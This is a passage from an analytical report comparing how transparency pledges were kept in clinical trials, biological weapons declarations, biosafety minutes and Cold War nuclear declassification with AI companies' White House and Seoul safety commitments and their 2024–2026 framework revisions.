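Most of the damage to accountability could have been avoided without revealing any designs. Haywood's instruction had no security purpose, and an independent official with access to the files could have objected to it. Such access helped make the cost of the B-2 bomber public. In the early 1980s only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes, and the Defense Department refused to disclose the bomber's cost. After years of pressure from legislators and journalists, Congress passed a law for 1988 and 1989 that kept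 certain features of the aircraft secret but required the department to disclose other information. The public then learned that each bomber would cost more than a billion dollars. The government eventually bought 20 for $44.7 billion, or about $2.2 billion each.

Secrecy delayed the argument over whether the bomber was worth the money until the government had already spent much of it. Secrecy may not have caused the bomber's high price, because open weapons programmes also overrun their budgets, and buying fewer aircraft raises the development cost per aircraft.

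Oversight can fail even when the overseer has a right to information. From 1946 Congress had a joint committee with a legal right to information about the atomic programme, yet the plutonium injections stayed hidden for decades. An overseer must also know what to ask for, have records to examine, and be willing to embarrass the programme. AI developers could meet the second condition now by keeping dated records of their safety tests and release decisions, including those they do not intend to publish.

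Confidential oversight can prevent only some of the harm from accidents. Confidential inspectors could have examined the cooling system at Mayak and made other plants fix theirs. But the families downwind had to know about the contamination to stop eating what they grew, so inspectors could not have protected them while keeping the explosion secret.

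## How transparency pledges were kept in medicine, biology and nuclear research

No rule obliged the authorities to make the public announcement that families downwind of Mayak needed. A transparency pledge is a public promise by an organisation or state to disclose specified information. It commits officials in advance to disclosing what they might later prefer to hide. Four such pledges are old enough to judge. Medical researchers must report the results of clinical trials, states declare their biological laboratories every year, American research institutions open the minutes of their biosafety committees to the public, and the US Department of Energy promised in 1993 to release many of its Cold War secrets.

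### How journals got researchers to register trials

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. If researchers publish only the good results, doctors will think the treatment works better than it does. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, give the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over trials it had suppressed, which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children.

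People can notice that a trial's results are missing only if they know the trial took place, so reformers wanted researchers to enter each trial in a public registry before it began. American law already required this for some trials, but Sim and Detmer report that compliance was incomplete.

Medical journals had more success. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a condition for publishing clinical trials. From 2005, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling participants if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry,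 rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

The editors could enforce their rule without inspectors or courts by checking for a registration number when a manuscript arrived. The rule also required registration before a trial started, when nobody knew whether the result would be embarrassing and the sponsor had little reason to hide the trial. Once a trial is on a public list, anyone can later see if its results are missing.

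The rule still left gaps. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. The editors also could not enforce the rule on researchers who did not want to publish in their journals, and registering a trial did not require anyone to report its results.

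### The 2007 law and the 2020 audit

In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires the sponsor of a covered trial (the organisation or person in charge of it) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date. That is the day researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Sponsors and critics disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

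In 2020 *The Lancet* published *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, an audit by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre. In September 2019 they downloaded the whole registry of more than 316,000 trials and checked each one against the legal criteria for reporting. They excluded 666 trials with official permission to delay and any trial whose status they could not establish from public data, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

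Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time, or 40.9%. Counting late reports raised the total to 2,686, or 63.8%. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018, six months after the first deadline.

Compliance varied greatly between sponsors. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside government. The odds for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials were nearly 12 times those for the quarter with the fewest. The US government had the lowest rate, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time.

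These differences suggest that many sponsors missed the deadline because they lacked staff or routines for reporting. Companies have the strongest commercial motive to hide a bad result, yet they did better than universities. Concealment probably still explains some of the missing results, because overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them.

The audit measured only what sponsors had posted on the registry. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, but journal publication doesn't satisfy the law. DeVito and colleagues defend this standard by citing research that found registry entries more complete than journal articles in many respects.

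More recent figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates medicines and enforces the law, announced that 29.6% of trials highly likely to be covered had no results on the registry, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two analyses may have selected trials differently and sponsors of older trials have had several more years to catch up. The FDA did not give the share reported on time.

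### Fines that nobody has paid

The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor for each day that a trial's results are late. In 2019 the maximum was $12,103 a day, or about $4.4 million a year for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could already have raised more than $4 billion, but they found no record of any fine.

An FDA analyst said in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action" and concentrated on the riskiest cases. The agency usually starts by sending a pre-notice, a letter warning of a possible violation. It may then send a formal notice of noncompliance, and a sponsor that fails to act within 30 days of that notice risks a fine.

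By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The agency's public table, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, still listed eight notices and no fines in July. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

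In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Eight formal notices in about five years is a small number compared with that backlog, so a sponsor that ignored the law could reasonably expect nothing to happen.

The size of the fine may be part of the problem, because officials may hesitate to threaten a doctor with a bill for millions over a small study. Half the trials in the audit had 57 participants or fewer, and three of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors or a foundation. A lower fine that the FDA charged automatically would probably change more behaviour. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices after a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), but it refused to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's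 *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Even an unenforced law seems to do more than a recommendation. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials that British universities had registered in America. Nearly all fell outside the American law, but the World Health Organization recommends posting results for every trial. By October 2020, about nine in ten of the trials past the deadline had no results on the registry. The comparison is rough, because the universities may have reported some trials on a European registry instead.

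### Who counts the missing trials

The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, where DeVito and colleagues work, publishes a running count of compliance on a website called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The government does not publish one. The website names each overdue trial and its sponsor, ranks the sponsors, and shows how much the government could have collected in fines.

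The law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own registry entries, so outsiders can hold them to what they have entered, as the website does. The Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the registry's staff know which trials the law covers but do not make this public, so the Institute's software works it out from other entries. The software waits an extra 30 days before listing a trial as overdue, in case the results are still being processed.

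*How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) argued for this kind of audit, and for holding individuals accountable, before the 2017 rule. There is still little evidence that such audits change behaviour. UAEM used the website's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors did not improve or got worse. The campaign may not have caused this small rise, because the FDA sent its own reminders on 30 March and UAEM gives no figures for similar sponsors that it did not press.

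### Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states and no inspectors. Instead, the members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, under what are known as confidence-building measures. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991.

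Each state is supposed to submit its declaration by 15 April. The declaration should cover the state's highest-security biological laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories. It should also cover any past work since 1946 on biological weapons or defences against them.

Because the duty has a deadline and a standard form, anyone can see who has failed to meet it. *CBM statistics* (2024), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the states that have submitted declarations. For about three decades, fewer than half of the members submitted one in a typical year, and more recently about half have. The UN publishes a declaration only if the state agrees, and usually only a minority have agreed.

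Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the declarations a promising tool but list several weaknesses: low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, restricted access, and too little analysis of what states submit. The last two weaknesses make each other worse. Zhores Medvedev reconstructed the Mayak explosion from published studies. Outsiders might likewise compare a state's declaration with its scientists' papers, but only if they are allowed to read the declaration.

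From 1987, the first year of the system, the Soviet Union submitted declarations that presented its biological work as peaceful or defensive, while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the weapons work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Officials at the time were still blaming the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths on contaminated meat.

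Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme from insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Russia declared only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, that offensive work had continued until March of that year. Western experts considered even that account incomplete.

The number of declarations is a poor measure of openness. A state with a secret programme has good reason to submit a reassuring form on time, while a small state with no dangerous laboratories may skip it because it has nothing to report and few officials to fill it in.

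Honest declarations still help because they give other states something specific to ask about, and a government that lies must keep its story consistent from year to year. But someone has to be able to check the declarations. The members have been discussing this in a working group, which set aside two days for confidence-building and transparency in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The group's mandate, set out in a background paper listed under UNIDIR (2026), treats transparency and verification as separate subjects and allows the group to propose legally binding measures on either.

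### The minutes of biosafety committees

The committees that review recombinant DNA work at American institutions have to keep minutes. Under the NIH guidelines, an institution must give these minutes to any member of the public who asks. For decades hardly anyone asked, so nobody knew how well institutions complied.

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, faxed 390 institutional biosafety committees to ask for their minutes. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities would not share them, and that some did not seem to have a working committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

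The survey eventually covered 439 committees. Fewer than 5% gave the public "adequate" access, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The Sunshine Project, a campaigning group, decided for itself what counted as adequate, so its percentage is less reliable than DeVito and colleagues' figures. But an institution that can't produce any minutes has broken the rule, however adequacy is defined.

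NIH responded quickly in writing. In May 2004, after several queries about the minutes, the head of its biotechnology office sent all the committees a memo about keeping minutes and giving the public access to them (Patterson, 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). The Sunshine Project (2006) then announced a second survey, gave the committees about six weeks to reply, and said it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any that did not.

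NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* warned institutions that the agency can suspend or end their funding if they break its guidelines. NIH sometimes intervened, as in 2007, when it decided that the committee at Virginia Tech was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency did not audit the committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder".

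Undark's reporters repeated Hammond's experiment by asking eight institutions in the New York area for recent minutes. After six weeks none had sent any. Four eventually did, and after almost five months a fifth reported that its minutes were ready. The test shows that some well-known institutions still could not or would not readily meet a duty that Hammond had publicised 17 years earlier. But eight institutions in one area can't represent the country, and universities in Georgia, North Carolina and Tennessee answered faster.

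Some institutions had reasons to be cautious about releasing minutes. Activists have harassed and threatened scientists, and minutes can reveal where a laboratory keeps dangerous microbes. But NIH lets institutions black out such details before release, so these risks justify redacting the minutes rather than withholding them all.

Boston University went further than the rule required and posted all its minutes online. It had promised full transparency after residents objected to its high-security laboratory for infectious diseases. The city also has its own biosafety rules and committee. Neighbours could delay the university's research, which probably influenced it more than the remote possibility of losing an NIH grant.

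NIH now requires every institution its guidelines cover to post committee minutes online for meetings from June 2025 onwards. This makes the promise much easier to check. Hammond had to write to hundreds of committees and wait, and an institution could blame the delay on a lost fax or a slow lawyer. Now an outsider can see on a website whether the minutes have been posted. Someone still has to look, and a committee can meet the requirement with minutes that reveal very little. The requirement may also change, because NIH proposes to replace the guidelines behind it.

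### The Openness Initiative of 1993

On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, announced that her department would "lift the veil of Cold War secrecy" (quoted by the National Academies). The department made America's nuclear weapons and had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, including records of human radiation experiments.

The first releases revealed 204 secret underground nuclear tests between 1963 and 1990, 36 of which had accidentally released radioactive particles into the air, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993). O'Leary also disclosed that government warehouses in six states held 33.5 tonnes of plutonium.

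In *Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy*, Aftergood (2000) describes how the department then set up an online catalogue of declassified documents and prohibited staff from classifying information about health, safety and the environment. It also reviewed all its reasons for secrecy, which Aftergood considers as important as any single release because no other agency had attempted it. The department was acting partly in its own interest, because officials believed that public distrust threatened its main programmes.

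O'Leary had promised a change of attitude rather than a specific number of documents by a set date, so nobody could measure the shortfall. Aftergood says only that declassification was faster than ever before, but never as fast as the public wanted or officials seemed to promise.

The initiative partly outlived O'Leary, who left in 1997. The Department of Energy recorded a sharp rise in declassification decisions in 1998 and attributed it to the review she had begun. By then, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?*, Weeks was asking whether the new habits would survive.

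### How spy scandals slowed declassification

The threat to those habits came from Congress and at first concerned a different policy. In 1995 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to release most historically valuable records automatically once they were 25 years old. The order exempted nuclear weapons information, but officials found some Restricted Data mixed into other files that had already become public. In 1998 Congress passed the Kyl Amendment, which prohibited the release of unreviewed records unless someone certified that they were "highly unlikely" to contain such data.

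The following year a congressional committee reported that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. Senator Trent Lott linked the damage to O'Leary's initiative and proposed a second amendment, which Congress passed. It applied the 1998 rules to hundreds of millions of pages that agencies had declassified between 1995 and 1998. Aftergood points out that agencies had released these pages under the President's order, so the amendment did not even cover releases under the Openness Initiative.

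Other accusations were wrong. Representative Curt Weldon repeatedly told the House that the administration had leaked the design of the W-87 warhead to a magazine. The magazine's picture was an artist's impression based on public information from an environmental group.

The department reported to Congress that old weapon designs are useful to a new nuclear state because they are simpler to build, and that official documents help such a state confirm what it has learned elsewhere. But among the accidental releases it described, the department found compelling evidence of only one case in which someone had obtained and used the secret information. In that case, a researcher used information about American weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. This is reassuring but inconclusive, because a foreign agent reading a file in a public archive would leave little evidence.

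The reversal changed the department's priorities. In 1993 O'Leary had renamed its Office of Classification the Office of Declassification. After the scandal Bill Richardson, then energy secretary, gave it a neutral name, the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. Reviewers had to spend time re-examining pages that were already public instead of releasing new ones. The basic restriction is still law. U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) reproduces a version that Congress enacted in December 2025. That version requires the department to check national security documents for Restricted Data before declassifying or releasing them.

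Congress could slow further releases, but it could not retract what had already been disclosed about the 204 tests and the plutonium. An organisation that expects its leaders or political support to change has a reason to disclose important facts early.

### What the better-kept pledges have in common

The pledges differ most in how easily an outsider could tell that someone had broken them.

| Pledge | Deadline | What outsiders could check | Result |
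|---|---|---|---|
| Registering trials (journals' rule) | Before the first participant enrols | Registration dates in a public registry | 64% registered in advance at seven California universities |
| Reporting trial results (US law) | One year after the main measurements end | Each trial and sponsor, by name | 40.9% on time and 63.8% in total, 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention declarations | 15 April each year | Who submitted, but often not what they declared | About half of members recently; no inspectors to check accuracy |
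| Biosafety minutes, before June 2025 | None; available on request | Only the replies to their own requests | Under 5% of committees gave adequate access |
| Openness Initiative | None | What the department chose to release | Large releases, then tighter rules |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. But the surveys of biosafety committees and the registry audit support the conclusion that a duty to disclose is easier to neglect when it applies only on request than when it has a deadline and a public register. A refused request stays between two parties, while anyone can check the register for a missed deadline. AI companies could follow the trial registry's example by announcing important safety tests before running them, so that outsiders could see if a result went unpublished.

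A register also needs someone outside the organisation to read it. The American government had all the data on late trials, but academics at Oxford produced the public count. Hammond did similar work on biosafety minutes by fax. Both efforts depended on outside money or personal persistence, and neither could force anyone to comply.

Tracking compliance was not enough to get most trials reported on time. The journals' rule had an advantage because editors automatically rejected papers that broke it, while the FDA has to decide on each fine separately and has so far never imposed one. Few other pledges have a gatekeeper as powerful as the editors, since researchers need publications for their careers and can't easily find an equally respected journal with looser rules.

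None of these features guarantees that a disclosure is true. An outside group counting declarations would have recorded the Soviet Union's as submitted, even though they were false. Sponsors of clinical trials are less likely to invent results because regulators can inspect the underlying records, and because knowingly submitting false information breaks the same law as submitting nothing. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one a comparable power to inspect.

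## How AI companies have kept their transparency pledges

AI companies have also promised to disclose things that nobody has the power to inspect. Outsiders must judge most of these pledges by what the companies choose to publish, so a broken pledge can look the same as one that was kept but never documented.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI made one of the earliest pledges. When its founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Neither statement specified how much OpenAI would publish, so it could publish much less without clearly breaking its word. But the charter gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing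 less, and when OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023, it also cited competition.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models by attacking them, and have outsiders do the same
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
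3. protect unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
7. research the risks of AI to society
8. apply AI to major social problems.

Only the sixth commitment is a transparency pledge to the public. Most of the others are promises about conduct, which outsiders can check only if a company publishes information about it.

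In May 2024 sixteen companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out how it will measure severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies had to release details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but could withhold details that would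 increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### The audit of the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the first set of promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They drew 30 indicators from the wording of the eight commitments and gave each of the 16 companies one point or none on each indicator. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only material the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

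OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. The other ten companies ranged from IBM, at 53.3%, down to Apple, at 13.3%. The published paper gives an average of 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the preprint gives 52%. By any of these figures, the companies had on average shown evidence for little more than half of what they promised.

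The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act on the commitments before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing business better. If so, high scores partly reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

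Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic said that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none met all three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

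Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a reward works only if people know about it.

Compliance was uneven even on the sixth commitment, the one that required publication. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. But OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators, which covered reporting its models' limitations and appropriate uses.

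### What a score of zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator if Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that it had kept that part of the promise. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing or that it had done the work without disclosing it. The researchers acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require public disclosure. Withholding details about the security of model weights might even be prudent, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief.

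Wang and colleagues reply that companies which make public promises to a government should show how they keep them, especially when one stated aim of the promises was to earn public trust. They add that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without harming themselves. Their reply is a good argument for including a reporting duty in the next set of commitments. But a score of zero still doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, and the 17% for weight security is better read as a measure of how much companies disclose about their security than of how secure they are.

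The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no models for sound or images automatically received the four points for labelling such content. Those points are worth 13.3%, so a company that made no such models and ignored every other commitment would have received the same score as Apple. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The audit also largely accepted companies' descriptions of their own practices without checking them.

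Vague wording makes compliance even harder to judge. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered rewards for reporting flaws, as they had promised, but excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even such a limited scheme "arguably complies with the commitment".

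The companies also did not have to report progress in any standard form. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for a statement on each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described the company's work in general terms and did not follow the numbering. Google answered point by point, but it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments as part of its evidence that it was keeping the promise to share information. Anthropic had a better method, a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what the company has done about it.

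### General openness, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose, whether or not they promised to. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, in large part because its researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The fall to 41 in the latest edition, of December 2025, was uneven. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* records drops of 37 points for Mistral and 14 for OpenAI, but only two for Amazon. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. All six faced the same new indicators, so tougher scoring alone can't explain the change in their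 order. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the best performers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

IBM scored 95 on the Index but only 53% in the audit of the White House commitments, while the companies with the highest audit scores finished in the middle of the Index. The two studies cover different years and subjects. Much of the Index covers training data and computing power, which the commitments hardly mention. A company can therefore keep most of its promises and still be fairly secretive if it never promised to disclose what outsiders most want to know.

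### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. The test is whether each signatory had one on its website by the time the follow-up summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Publication dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) suggest that the deadline worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Naver and Magic followed within two months of it. Seven companies then published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, although one of them, xAI, published only a draft, which it finished in August.

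The other eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, 19 months after the summit. Companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

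The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent assessment to include the Seoul commitments, which are one of its ten indicators of how well companies share information. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and no other company scored above a D+. The experts noted that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still lacked a full framework.

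These grades depend more on opinion than METR's count does. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their weights for anyone to examine. That may be a fair complaint about Mistral's overall grade of F, but the company signed a promise to publish a framework, and releasing weights does not fulfil it.

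*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear whether companies follow the safety frameworks they publish. It names Anthropic and G42 as companies that have promised to commission outside reviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

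### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The sixth White House commitment calls for a report on every significant new model that a company releases to the public, but sets no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

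The explanation is reasonable for a test with a few selected users, but within a week of the release Google had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app, so people were relying on it before they could read its safety test results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release, and Google said it was fulfilling them. Both positions are arguable, because the Seoul text requires openness but sets no deadline, and the company decides what counts as a release. The sponsor of a clinical trial, by contrast, can't postpone its reporting deadline by calling the trial experimental.

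Google published its report after a delay of only three weeks. The case matters mainly because a company could use the same reasoning to delay a report for much longer.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks in 2026

Safety frameworks are also weak as promises because the company can change them. Zhu collected every public version and traced each commitment from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change if it altered how the commitment bound the company, for example by raising a threshold or replacing "will" with "may". The table gives the results for the six main revisions of 2026.

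| Company and month | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Of the existing commitments that changed, companies weakened, removed or relocated 117 and strengthened 45. They also added 121 new commitments to their frameworks. Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened slightly more commitments than they weakened. Each commitment counts equally in these totals, although some matter far more than others. For example, Microsoft now has to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six, while xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model may lie in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

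The most important changes are to pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, which the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for a company acting alone.

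That argument is serious, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one, and a promise that nobody expects it to keep is worth little. But the Seoul commitment not to develop a model with intolerable risks contains no exception for companies that have lost their lead, so Anthropic's new wording is hard to reconcile with it. Meta's change is easier to defend. Its old framework barred it from releasing a high-risk model, and the new one allows release if safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The Seoul text permits this, because its thresholds apply to risks that a company has not adequately mitigated.

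Some disclosure pledges became more definite. Anthropic, for instance, now promises to produce risk reports every three to six months. Previously, a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power or six months of further development triggered an assessment. Outsiders can check whether a report is on time more easily than they can check a company's calculation of computing power. A report may still come too late if a model improves quickly between two dates.

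### Changes the companies did not announce

When a company loosens a promise openly, people can at least object. Zhu therefore compared revisions with the companies' own accounts of them, such as lists of changes or blog posts. Eight revisions between 2024 and 2026 had such an account, and those revisions contained 392 changes that mattered. For 252 of these changes (64%), someone who read only the account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as an announcement.

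Although Anthropic's account of its February revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was giving up its pledge to pause, it did not identify 58 of the 86 changes under the strict test. One change it never mentioned was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds, but it had removed the only number from one of them, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. xAI has never published an account of any revision. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a narrower text but kept the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones.

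Companies failed to announce 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. If vague mentions count as announcements, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but describe weakenings less precisely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the staff who write about the changes may just be more interested in what is new.

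The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu designed the scoring rules and settled the disputed cases alone. Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the second-reader checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies whose documents were studied. The models' coding was consistent on whether a commitment had changed, but less so on whether a company had announced the change. Grouping the changes by section of the document lowers the 64% to 49%. Zhu has published the documents and every coding decision, so readers can check any example.

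Zhu proposes that companies list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California and the EU already require developers to explain revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy the rules. Anthropic comes closest to a full list, since it has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

### Which pledges outsiders can count

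The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the pledge most like the duties that worked best in medicine. It had a deadline and a list of the companies that had to publish, and anyone could check whether they had. METR could therefore name the companies that failed to publish, whereas nobody can confidently name those that have broken the promise to protect model weights. But nobody could penalise the companies METR named, and a count of frameworks includes weak ones as well as strong ones.

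Outsiders can only partly check whether companies have kept the White House promise to publish model reports. They know when a company releases a model and can look for each required subject in its report. But the 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, or than the company's own best, so a company can dispute whether a release qualifies. Promises to empower safety teams or protect children can't be checked until someone decides what would count as keeping them.

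Newer pledges have mostly repeated these faults. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement calls for independent audits and for a board committee at each company to review reports on the company's internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Outsiders could count the audits if each company had to announce when one took place and who carried it out. In December several of the same companies signed ten further principles. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as a guide to "responsible development".

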